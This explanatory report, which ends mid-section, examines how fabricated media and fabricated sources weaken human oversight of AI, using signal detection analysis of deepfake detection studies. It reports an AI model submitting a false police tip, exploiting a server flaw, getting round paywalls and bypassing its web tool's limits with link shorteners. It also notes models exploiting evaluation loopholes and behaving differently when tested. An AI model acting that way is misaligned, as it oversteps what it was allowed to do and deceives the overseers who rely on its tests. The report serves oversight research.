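# How a degraded information environment undermines human oversight of AI systems

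## What human oversight of AI asks of evaluators and their evidence

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to monitor, judge and correct an AI system, during its training, while it operates, or from outside as reviewers and regulators. An evaluator is anyone whose judgement steers or checks such a system: a paid rater, an operator, an auditor or a regulator. Evaluators seldom see directly what a system has done in the world, so they rely on evidence. Much of it reaches them through the information environment, which is the sources, media and channels they draw on and how much of the material in each is true or fabricated. Generative AI has made convincing fabrications easy to produce, which also gives people a reason to doubt genuine material. The question is how, and how much, this damages oversight.

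### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved homicides. The form indicated that the sender might know something about one of the murders listed there. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

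The police first heard of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after it was submitted. They then searched the site's records and found the submission, which had been labelled as spam and never forwarded to them. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get round limits in its own web tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that it also cut live web access for its internal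 evaluations.

Because of the spam label, no detective wasted a day on a false lead. But the label also hid a trace of an AI system misbehaving, and the police found it only after somebody told them to look. The case involved no deepfakes or propagandists, so it is weak evidence that fabricated media harm oversight. It does illustrate the situation overseers are usually in, where the fact they need is in a channel full of junk and they have no particular reason to open it.

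### Where people oversee AI

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. The definition is mainly meant for someone assigned to watch a particular system. This report uses the term more broadly to include people who rate a model's answers before its release and people who examine it from outside.

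Raters come first in time. Human feedback consists of ratings or comparisons of AI outputs by people, which developers use to train or test a model. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists data from labelling services and paid contractors among the training material of the model that sent the Philadelphia tip. A common way of using comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which runs roughly as follows:

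1. The developer gives the model a prompt and collects two or more answers.
2. A rater reads the answers and marks the better one.
3. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual version the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean 50%; a lead of one point means about 73%.
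4. The developer adjusts the original model, over many rounds of trial and error, so that its answers score highly with the reward model. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters, and no person reads most of the answers it scores. The reward model learned from the raters' choices, whether or not they were correct, so a model trained with it can learn the raters' errors.

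Once a system is running, the evaluator's job is to watch it and step in when needed. Sterz and colleagues mention a factory robot with a stop button, and an admissions tool whose recommendations the person in charge can disregard. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that such rules presuppose that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is.

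Outside reviewers have the most distant view. They include auditors, regulators and sometimes organizations that did not seek the role, such as a police department with a web form. Their involvement can still reveal things that insiders miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that staff assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluation group, found a set that the company's own search had overlooked and that contained a further incident. Governments face a harder task. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may therefore entrench ineffective measures, while one that waits may leave the public exposed.

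### What evaluators go on

An evaluator can draw on four kinds of evidence: the output itself, the sources it cites, records of the system's actions and reasoning, and reports of what happens in the world. The state of the information environment matters greatly for some of these and hardly matters for others.

Some AI outputs can be checked mechanically. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, and a program either passes a test or fails it, regardless of how much fabricated news is circulating. Naito excludes mechanically checkable work from his argument about overloaded reviewers. People still have to decide whether the theorem as stated, or the test as written, captures what they wanted, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly exploit loopholes in evaluations. Those loopholes are faults in the test, which more reliable media would not fix. Most outputs,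 however, can't be checked mechanically. To judge a summary of a drug's side effects or an account of a border clash, the evaluator needs facts from other sources.

Evaluators often check an AI's output against the sources it cites. Looking up a source can reveal that it does not exist, but if the source exists and is false, finding it makes an evaluator more likely to accept a false claim. Expert reviewers miss even nonexistent sources. According to figures that Naito cites, about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer-science conferences, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. The reviewers could have caught these with a search. Fabricated sources that do exist are harder to detect, so there is little reason to expect evaluators to catch them.

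Records are better protected, because logs of commands, page visits and written reasoning come from the developer's own machines, and fake video elsewhere does not alter them. But Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so even an accurate log of a test can give a wrong idea of how the system behaves outside it. The protection is also incomplete, because evaluators judging whether an agent acted sensibly on the web need to know whether the pages it read were true. And once a transcript leaves the company, a regulator or newspaper that receives it has to ask whether it is authentic, as with any other document.

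Complaints, news stories, footage, users' testimony and incident reports are the evidence most exposed to a degraded information environment. They are also frequently the only evidence of what a system did to people, and an evaluator who distrusts them all has nothing to replace them with.

### Knowing enough to intervene

Sterz and colleagues hold that human oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and they take four conditions to be jointly necessary and sufficient for a person to do this effectively. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not provide. The second is epistemic access, or "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The third is self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which a severely sleep-deprived operator may lack. The fourth is fitting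 intentions, the will to do the job properly, which a racist supervising an admissions system lacks however well informed he is. On their account, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The information environment mainly affects epistemic access. A stop button works whether the report that prompts someone to press it is true or forged. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had the power to cut off web access and eventually did. The police had the power to complain, and presumably would have done so in July had they known. Epistemic access is also demanding, because the overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions are available and what each would do. Sterz and colleagues require enough knowledge for the purpose, not perfect knowledge, and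 they leave open how much is enough.

They also list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, fourteen of which affect epistemic access. Training, expertise in the field and explanations of the system's outputs improve it. Exhaustion, time pressure and automation bias, the habit of letting a machine's answer replace one's own search for information, reduce it. All fourteen concern the system, the person or the job, and none concerns the reliability of sources outside the workplace. They don't claim the list is complete, and the omission is understandable, since someone overseeing a factory robot can observe it directly. The omission matters far more for someone checking a chatbot's account of a war, who usually has to rely on outside sources.

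Experiments on overseers have not closed this gap. In *Don't blame me*, a 2026 study of moral responsibility in human oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. Power and knowledge seem to be linked in the overseer's mind. But the finding concerns how knowledgeable people felt, which can differ from what they knew, and fabricated evidence can easily make people feel knowledgeable when they are misinformed.

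### The argument to be tested

The case that a degraded information environment undermines oversight rests on four premises.

1. Oversight works only as far as evaluators' judgements track the facts.
2. Those judgements rest on evidence that evaluators cannot fully check themselves.
3. A degraded environment makes the evidence less telling, or leads evaluators to credit it wrongly.
4. The resulting errors do not cancel out. They pass into models and decisions.

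The first premise follows closely from the condition of epistemic access, but it is slightly too strong. Some safeguards work even if nobody judges anything correctly. For example, a model with no internet connection cannot send a tip to the police, whatever its overseers believe. But somebody still has to know that the connection is off. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the real internet.

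The second premise is well supported, mostly by the sheer number of transcripts to review. After the overlooked transcripts came to light, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would need about 77 working years to finish. The company's staff therefore had little alternative to using one of its own models to review its models' records.

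Naito expresses the general problem as an inequality, V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs awaiting review, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the time available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers skip some outputs or read all of them less carefully. For example, when a promotion cuts the hours a patent examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less often valid. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the capacity delays the shortfall by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it applies to fields where anybody can submit work, so a hospital that controls its own caseload may keep up.

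The third premise contains two different claims, which a small invented example can separate. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a delivery robot has injured someone, and then a video of the injury appears. If such a video would turn up 60% of the time after a real injury and 1% of the time without one, the regulator should now be about 87% sure. Let cheap fabrication raise that 1% to 10%, and the same video justifies only 40%. The evidence has become less telling, and no amount of care in weighing it will restore what it has lost. Crediting it wrongly is a further mistake: a regulator who stays at 87% believes too much, and one who throws the video out and stays at 10% believes too little. (Psychologists keep a similar distinction between discrimination, how well a judge separates fake from genuine, and response bias, the judge's general leaning towards one answer.)

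There is little direct evidence on whether this premise holds for reviewers of AI output. Naito argues that readers who know a statement's source can tell how it came about, for instance whether it reports a measurement or a guess, and so which standard to hold it to. Otherwise they have to work this out from the text alone. He expects uncertainty about origins to slow review, but adds that the size of the effect "has not been measured".

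The fourth premise, that errors cancel, holds when the errors are independent. If five raters each have an independent 30% chance of picking the worse answer, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. With 25 raters, the figure drops below 2%. But if all 25 have read and believed the same fabricated report, the extra raters don't make the majority more accurate. A degraded environment seems likely to produce shared errors like this, because evaluators use the same search engines and read the same news. A regulator deciding a single case has no other judgments to average.

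Institutions also cannot count on noticing when review gets worse. They respond to the errors they catch, as Naito observes, and those they miss generate no feedback. If 5% of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they find 40 and miss 10. If the volume triples at the same error rate and reviewers catch only half the errors, they find 75 and miss 75. They catch nearly twice as many errors as before, which could easily be mistaken for better vigilance.

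Few studies test how fabricated information affects evaluators' ratings and, in turn, the models trained on them. Researchers have mostly studied separately how well people spot fakes, whom they trust, and what faulty ratings do to a model. Most participants in the experiments on fabricated media were members of the public, without an evaluator's training, tools or reasons to check. A direct test would give one group of raters a search tool seeded with fabricated pages and another group a clean one, train a model on each group's ratings, and compare the two models' mistakes.

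## How to measure an evaluator's reliability

An evaluator who catches every doctored video may be good at telling real videos from fakes, or may reject every video. To find out which, a tester has to include genuine items as well as fakes and count the errors on each separately. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, turns those counts into one number for skill and another for the evaluator's bias toward calling items real or fake.

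### Skill and leaning

The theory assumes that every item gives the judge some impression of fakeness. Fakes give stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary among both fakes and genuine items, so they form two overlapping bell curves. The judge picks a cut-off and answers "fake" to anything above it. Skill is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and leaning is the position of the cut-off.

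Nobody can observe these curves directly, but two test results are enough to locate them. Let H be the share of fakes that the judge calls fake, and F the share of genuine items that the judge calls fake. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) ≈ 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) ≈ −1.

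Suppose a judge calls 84% of fakes and 16% of genuine items fake. The cut-off then sits one standard deviation below the average fake and one above the average genuine item, so the two averages are two standard deviations apart. In general:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discrimination, and a judge who guesses scores zero. The second, the criterion c, measures how far the cut-off is from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the judge leans towards "genuine", and a negative c towards "fake". Both formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide, which is usually only roughly true.

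Raw accuracy combines an evaluator's skill at telling fake items from genuine ones with their bias toward one answer. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 fakes and 100 genuine items. Ann calls 60 of the fakes and 40 of the genuine items fake, while Bea calls 95 of the fakes and 75 of the genuine items fake. Both are right 120 times, an accuracy of 60%. But Ann has a d′ of 0.51 and a c of 0, while Bea has a d′ of 0.97 and a c of −1.16. Bea is nearly twice as good at telling the items apart, but she loses that advantage by calling too many genuine items fake. With a neutral cut-off she would be right 69% of the time, so she needs to be less suspicious. Ann's cut-off is already neutral, so she needs training or better tools.

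Accuracy also depends on the proportion of fakes. If only 5% of items are fake, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 95% of the time. The best value for c is not always zero, because an evaluator should lean towards "genuine" when fakes are rare, or when rejecting a true complaint does more harm than believing a false one.

### A test with 36 video clips

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips of about ten seconds each to 87 people with no professional experience in AI, computer graphics or video production. Half the clips were real footage and half were AI-generated. The viewers could replay a clip as often as they liked and were not told how many were generated.

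Five designers made the generated clips in three ways. Text-to-video starts from a written description alone, image-to-video sets a still picture in motion, and outpainting extends real footage beyond its original frame. Viewers recognised 79% of the image-to-video clips, 49% of the outpainted ones and 43% of the text-to-video ones. There were six of each, so H is the plain average, 0.57. They judged 64% of the real clips correctly, which makes F 0.36. Then:

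- d′ = 0.176 − (−0.358) ≈ 0.53
- c = −½(0.176 − 0.358) ≈ +0.09

A d′ of 0.53 is poor. Even with a neutral cut-off and an even mix of items, it gives only about 60% accuracy, which is what the viewers achieved.

The value of c is odder, because Sarfraz and colleagues' own figures show a slight lean toward answering "real", yet they report "a general bias toward assuming synthetic origins". Viewers answered "real" about 53.5% of the time, although only half the clips were real. They mistook 43% of the generated clips for real footage and 36% of the real clips for generated footage. The researchers inferred a bias from the 36% alone, but people with little skill make many errors in both directions, and a bias shows up only when one kind of error outnumbers the other.

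The claim does hold for nature scenes, where viewers judged about 52% of the real clips and more than half of the generated ones to be generated. With just 18 clips of each kind, a different selection could easily have changed the sign of c. The safest reading is that these viewers had little overall bias toward either answer.

The average also hides large differences in skill between types of generated video. If F stays at 0.36, d′ is 1.16 for image-to-video, 0.33 for outpainting and 0.18 for text-to-video, which is close to guessing. The designers picked the best of several attempts for each clip, as a forger would. Professional evaluators usually have more to go on than a silent ten-second clip, such as a caption, a sender or a second source, so these numbers measure detection by eye alone, not a whole review process.

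An organisation could measure its own evaluators this way by slipping items of known origin into their queues, but it would need many such items. With 18 fakes and 18 genuine items, an evaluator whose true d′ is 0.53 could easily score anywhere from −0.3 to 1.4. With 500 of each, the range narrows to roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

### Why average ratings mislead

In many misinformation experiments, people rate how true or reliable items seem, and researchers measure discernment as the average rating for genuine items minus the average for fakes. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show that this difference can grow when nobody's judgement has improved.

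Higham and his co-authors model people who rate headlines from 1 to 7, and fix d′, the raters' ability to tell true headlines from fake ones, at 1 throughout. When the raters spread their scores over the whole scale, true headlines average 4.50 and fake ones 3.50, a gap of 1.00. The gap rises to 1.18 when the raters demand more before giving a high score, and to 2.18 when they are neutral but give mostly 1s and 7s. Higham had the same problem as a lecturer when he moved from Canada, where essays averaged about 70%, to Britain. He re-marked a batch to bring the average down to about 62%, though he thought no worse of the essays.

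Higham and colleagues recommend a measure known as the area under the curve, or AUC. It can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Across their three models it varies by only 0.019. The choice of measure can reverse a finding: for *Bad News*, an online game meant to train players against fake news, the gap in average ratings had grown after play, but the AUC hardly moved, from 0.82 to 0.83. (Whether such training sharpens people or only makes them warier is still in dispute.)

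Human feedback often takes the form of comparisons, which avoid part of this problem. When a rater chooses between an answer that relies on a genuine source and one that relies on a fabricated source, general suspicion counts equally against both, so the rater's accuracy depends only on d′. A d′ of 0.53 gives a 65% chance of picking the answer with the genuine source. Suspicion does distort the choice when only one answer cites evidence.

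### Three kinds of damage

An information environment can spoil an evaluator's judgement in three separate ways, and the clip experiment gives realistic starting values for all of them.

Fakes may become harder to tell from genuine items, which lowers d′. If forgers switched from image-to-video to text-to-video, the viewers in that experiment would catch 43% of the fakes instead of 79%, while still rejecting 36% of the real clips.

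People may also become more suspicious, which lowers c and leaves d′ unchanged. If c falls by 0.5, the viewers catch 75% of the fakes instead of 57%, but they also reject 56% of the genuine items instead of 36%. Their accuracy on an even mix of fake and genuine items barely changes, from 60.5% to 59.7%, so anyone who tracked only accuracy would miss the shift. A test that contained only fakes would show a large improvement.

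The remaining kind of damage needs no change in the evaluator at all. The base rate, b, is the share of items in a channel that are fake. Among the items an evaluator accepts, the share that are really genuine is

(1 − b)(1 − F) / [(1 − b)(1 − F) + b(1 − H)].

With H at 0.57, F at 0.36 and 5% of items fake, the probability that an item judged genuine is in fact genuine is 0.608 / (0.608 + 0.0215), or 97%. The evaluator's judgment adds little here, since 95% of the items were genuine to begin with. When half the items are fake, the probability drops to 60%.

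The viewers' verdicts of "fake" are more likely to be correct when fakes are more common. When 5% of items are fake, only 8% of the items that the viewers call fake really are. When half are fake, that share rises to 61%.

These changes can also affect one another. An evaluator who learns that a channel has filled with fakes should become more suspicious of it, so some fall in c is reasonable. The fall is a mistake when it is larger than the rise in fakes warrants, or when it spreads from a bad channel to good ones. The changes also need different remedies, since a detection tool may raise d′ and instructions may move c, but neither reduces the number of fakes that reach the evaluator.

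### How much a video tells the viewer

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Fallis argues that when fakes circulate, videos carry less information, so people lose something even when a particular video is genuine and they believe it. He defines a signal R as carrying the information that S if R is more probable when S is true than when it is false, or P(R|S) > P(R|not-S). The larger the ratio of these probabilities, the more information R carries. In the earlier example of the delivery robot, the ratio fell from 60 to 6. Fallis compares videos to the colouring of the venomous coral snake, which harmless king snakes share. As king snakes multiply, the colouring becomes a worse guide to venom, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

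Fallis's ratio covers two of the three kinds of damage. A convincing video of something that never happened becomes more likely if forgers make more fakes or if viewers get worse at spotting them. The ratio leaves out the third kind, excessive suspicion, because a genuine video carries as much information as before even if an evaluator dismisses it and fails to learn from it.

In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) treats knowledge as a true belief with adequate grounds. Fakes can interfere with each part of this by deceiving people into false beliefs, making them too wary to form true ones, or weakening the grounds for the true beliefs they do form.

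On the question of which fakes matter, Harris settles on the probability that a fake exists, counting only fakes that are relevant to the question and convincing to the audience. Existing fakes are not the only ones that matter. Suppose a genuine video shows a candidate using a slur, and the candidate's opponents were about to forge such a video when the real one turned up. Viewers could very easily have been fooled, although no fake exists. Nor is the mere ability to make fakes enough, or photographs would have stopped being good evidence long ago, because plenty of people can doctor them convincingly.

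This affects which base rate an evaluator should use. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace found about 15,000 deepfakes online, 96% of them pornographic, and that total is of very little help in judging whether a video of a politician's speech is real. An overall rate of fakes can also be far lower than the rate among disputed videos. Suppose a channel holds 1,000 videos, of which 50 are fake, and 41 of those fakes are among the 100 videos that show disputed incidents. If an evaluator as skilled as the clip viewers accepts a disputed video, it is genuine 68% of the time, not the 97% that the channel's overall rate would suggest. Forgers choose subjects where a fake will benefit them, so overseers investigating an accusation should probably expect a higher rate of fakes than the channel's average.

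*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (Matthews, 2023) sets a stricter standard. In a well-known thought experiment, a driver in a district full of painted barn fronts happens to look at a real barn, so the driver's belief that it is a barn is true only by luck. Matthews argues that a single sophisticated deepfake, if a viewer could easily have watched it, can make true beliefs from online video lucky in the same way. By this standard, viewers could lose knowledge even if H, F and the base rate hardly changed. This standard seems too demanding for oversight, which needs only enough knowledge for the decision at hand. A regulator whose accepted evidence is genuine 97% of the time can usually act on it.

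### Recordings as a check on testimony

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, worries more that people will reflexively distrust all recordings than that they will believe fakes. She argues that recordings are a backstop for testimony. Sometimes a recording corrects a particular statement. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, and had to resign after she released an audio recording. People are also more careful about what they say when they describe a public event, because they know a camera may have caught it. Rini thinks this effect matters more than the corrections. A series of public disputes over whether recordings are real could destroy it, and recordings would then be only as trustworthy as the people who supplied them.

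In terms of signal detection, this predicts that c will fall for recordings in general. Rini adds that distrust of recordings also raises the base rate of false testimony if speakers no longer fear being contradicted by a recording. The formulas don't include this effect. It would be a serious loss for overseers, because a company has more reason to be truthful about whether its robot hit a pedestrian if there were cameras in the street and people will believe the footage.

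Rini was speculating about the next five or ten years and measured nothing. Five years later, the viewers in the clip experiment leaned slightly towards answering "real". This is weak evidence against her, because nobody was publicly disputing those clips or had anything to gain from dismissing them.

Rini answers the objection that photographs survived Photoshop by arguing that video has kept them credible, since people who doubt a photograph ask to see footage of the same event. A second recording can likewise back up the first. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and claimed that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed him doing it. A second video proves much less if a forger can produce another angle overnight.

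Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that relying on recordings has always involved trusting other people. Just as someone who reads a thermometer relies on those who designed, built and maintained it, someone who watches a video relies on the people who film, edit and distribute videos, and on the norms that keep them honest. On this view, deepfakes make an already imperfect practice less reliable but do not fundamentally change it.

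His historical evidence is strong. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed spirits, a New York newspaper asked who could now trust a photograph. Two years later, Eugène Appert faked pictures of Paris Commune atrocities by pasting the heads of Communards onto actors' bodies. Faking was routine in the American press from the 1880s, and it declined mainly because news photographers built a professional identity that made faking shameful.

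*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) uses a comparison with animal signals to explain why such a practice might last. Senders and receivers often both want accurate pictures, faking a video takes more effort than recording one, and professions punish members who cheat. Even forgers need most videos to be genuine, because otherwise nobody would believe theirs.

The argument that convincing deepfakes are too hard to make is weaker than it was. In 2022, making one still took a graphics processor, editing skills and a lot of footage of the target. By 2025, the designers in the clip experiment could type a description, and viewers recognized fewer than half of the resulting clips as fake. This also makes Habgood-Coote's observation that most deepfakes are "superbly janky" out of date. The clips showed film, historical and nature scenes, though, so a well-known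 politician's face might be harder to fake.

Shared interests and punishment still help, but mostly where senders are identifiable and have something to lose. A news agency can dismiss a photographer who fakes a picture, whereas an anonymous visitor to a police tip page risks very little. An evaluator therefore has good reason to be more lenient with the agency than with the tip page, because norms keep the base rate of fakes lower there, although they don't make a good fake easier to spot.

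Habgood-Coote seems right that the loss is one of degree, since no value of H, F or the base rate marks the point where recordings stop being a special kind of evidence. But the loss can still be large, as a fall from 97% to 60% is, and trust may be slow to rebuild, since newspaper photography took decades to earn its reputation for honesty.

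## Synthetic media: how well people tell real from generated

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video generated or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media showing a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. In most detection experiments, people judge only whether an item is synthetic, but an evaluator usually wants to know whether the item is good evidence for what it supposedly shows.

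### Generated, edited, miscaptioned or merely false

In October 2026, people shared a video of a mushroom cloud and falsely claimed that it showed Ukrainian military losses. According to *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, the clip was made with AI and had been circulating since 2025. Full Fact also looked into posts about attacks on Riyadh airport. Some of the footage was AI-generated, but one video was old footage of Dubai airport.

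The Dubai video is harder to catch for anyone who relies on spotting AI, because a camera recorded it and even a perfect AI detector would not flag it. An evaluator has to search for earlier copies or find somebody who recognises the terminal. Hand-edited photographs, like Appert's pictures of the Paris Commune, contain no AI either. Anyone can also type a false complaint without a picture, in which case the evaluator can only check whether its claims are true.

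An evaluator who rejects everything synthetic could also throw out a true report, such as one from a witness who used AI to sharpen a dark photograph or translate a statement.

### About 56% on average

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled the results of 56 papers. An earlier version of their review, *As good as chance*, puts the total number of participants at 86,155 and breaks accuracy down by medium:

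| Medium | Results pooled | Accuracy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

The review describes detection as being at chance level because every interval includes 50%. That result reflects uncertainty in the estimates as much as people's skill. The audio interval is so wide that people could be very bad at the task or quite good at it.

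Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still images of faces, with 13,197 participants. They concluded that people do better than chance, with an accuracy of 56.1%. This is less than a percentage point from Diel and colleagues' average, and on both estimates people get about 44 items in every 100 wrong. The reviews differ over how certain it is that people do better than chance.

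Diel and colleagues also estimated that people recognise only 39% of deepfakes. On an even mix of real and generated items, an overall accuracy of 55.5% would mean that people judge about 72% of genuine items correctly. This implies a d′ of about 0.3 and a clear bias towards answering "genuine", although the calculation is rough because the 39% and 55.5% estimates rest on different sets of results. Stockner and colleagues also found higher accuracy on real faces than on generated ones.

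Training and tools help. Accuracy rose to 65.1% in the 15 results that Diel and colleagues pooled for methods such as training with feedback, help from AI, and exaggerating a fake's distortions to make them easier to see. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% accuracy in experiments designed to improve detection. With a d′ of 0.3, even a perfectly neutral cut-off gives only 56%, so a change in how readily people call items fake could hardly explain these gains by itself. People in these experiments probably did get better at telling the items apart, but they still misjudged more than a third of them.

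It is less clear how long such training stays useful once forgers change their tools. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, cites a 2025 experiment in which three kinds of training all improved people's accuracy and confidence in detecting generated faces. But those faces came from StyleGAN, a family of generators that predates today's image models, and the newer models' images may not have the same telltale flaws.

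### Why portrait experiments disagree

The averages also hide large differences between experiments. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 20 portraits each to 1,664 people aged 20 to 69. The portraits came from a pool of 70 photographs and 140 images that the researchers generated in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Participants averaged 85% correct. A reanalysis of the data, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), gives 84.7% for the generated portraits and 85.7% for the real ones. This works out to a d′ of about 2.1, four times the figure for the viewers of the silent video clips.

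By contrast, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 54% among 165 people shown pictures of men and women. Pavão ran the generator Midjourney several times for each picture and kept the most realistic results. This probably accounts for much of the gap, though the generators and participants also differed. Pavão argues that people who post such images also pick their best attempts. A forger with something to gain certainly would, so 54% is the more realistic figure for evidence faked to deceive.

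A generator's age is a poor guide to how often people mistake its images for real ones. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,203 students on faces from StyleGAN2, which is several years older than ChatGPT-4o's image generator. The students recognised only 31% of the generated faces but accepted 67% of the real ones. StyleGAN2 makes only the type of picture its developers trained it on, and here they trained it on faces from the same collection that supplied the study's real photographs. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 can draw almost anything, but many of Kim and Kim's participants thought the images looked like paintings.

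Kim and Kim also found that people on computers scored 3.7 points higher than people on phones, and that accuracy fell by 0.6 points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers. People chose their own devices, so the device may not be the cause. Still, an organisation whose reviewers approve photographs on their phones has good reason to test whether they would be more accurate on computers.

### Judging photographs from ordinary disputes

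Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, came closest to an evaluator's task. They collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people send to insurers and online shops, 20 in each of ten categories, including car damage, spoiled food, receipts and parcels on doorsteps. They left out studio-quality shots and included pictures with poor framing or motion blur. An AI model then described each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from the description. The researchers used all 1,200 generated images.

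The judges were 136 adults with no forensic training. Each saw ten real photographs and ten generated ones, knew that some might be fake, and answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and gave reasons. Tan and colleagues did not let them zoom in, to imitate the small, fixed pictures on claims websites.

Leaving aside the 5% of answers that were "unsure", the judges were right 64.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic and accepted 34.6% of the generated ones as real. This gives a d′ of 0.76 and practically no leaning either way. Four AI models took the same test, and their errors looked completely different:

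| Source of the picture | Called synthetic by people | Called synthetic by AI models (average of four) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Real photographs | 35.8% | 0% |

People did slightly better than chance at detecting images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max, although Tan and colleagues describe the results as no better than a coin flip. Participants called 48.5% of the hardest generator's images synthetic, compared with 36% of real photographs, which gives a d′ of about 0.33. If they had been guessing, the two rates would have been about the same. This ability is still far too weak to settle a claim about whether an image is real.

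The lack of overall bias is also a bit misleading, because the judges erred in different directions on different subjects. They called 51.3% of real receipts synthetic but missed only 29.1% of the fake ones. With damaged electronics, they called 31.2% of the real photographs synthetic and missed 43.1% of the fakes. A company that tested its reviewers on a mixed sample might therefore find no bias, even if they were rejecting about half of its customers' genuine receipts.

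People who mistook a real receipt for a generated one pointed to creases, a warped outline or misaligned text, all of which are normal on thermal paper. Advising people to look harder for flaws would probably lead them to reject more real receipts. Tan and colleagues suggest training people to tell ordinary imperfections from the ones that generators produce.

The AI models never rejected a real photograph in 800 attempts, but they accepted more than half of the fakes. Ordinary knowledge sometimes gave people an advantage over the models. One generated picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes, and a participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. All four models classified it as real with high confidence.

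Asking several models gives less protection than it would if their mistakes were independent. All four models missed the same 38.8% of fakes, whereas four independent detectors with the same average skill would all miss about 10%. People and models overlapped less in their mistakes, so combining their judgments would catch more fakes. Still, most people and most models were wrong about the same 15.2% of images. These models date from late 2025, and by August 2026 newer ones outperformed young adults on portraits, according to the portrait reanalysis. Image generators have also improved since late 2025.

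### How much confidence is worth

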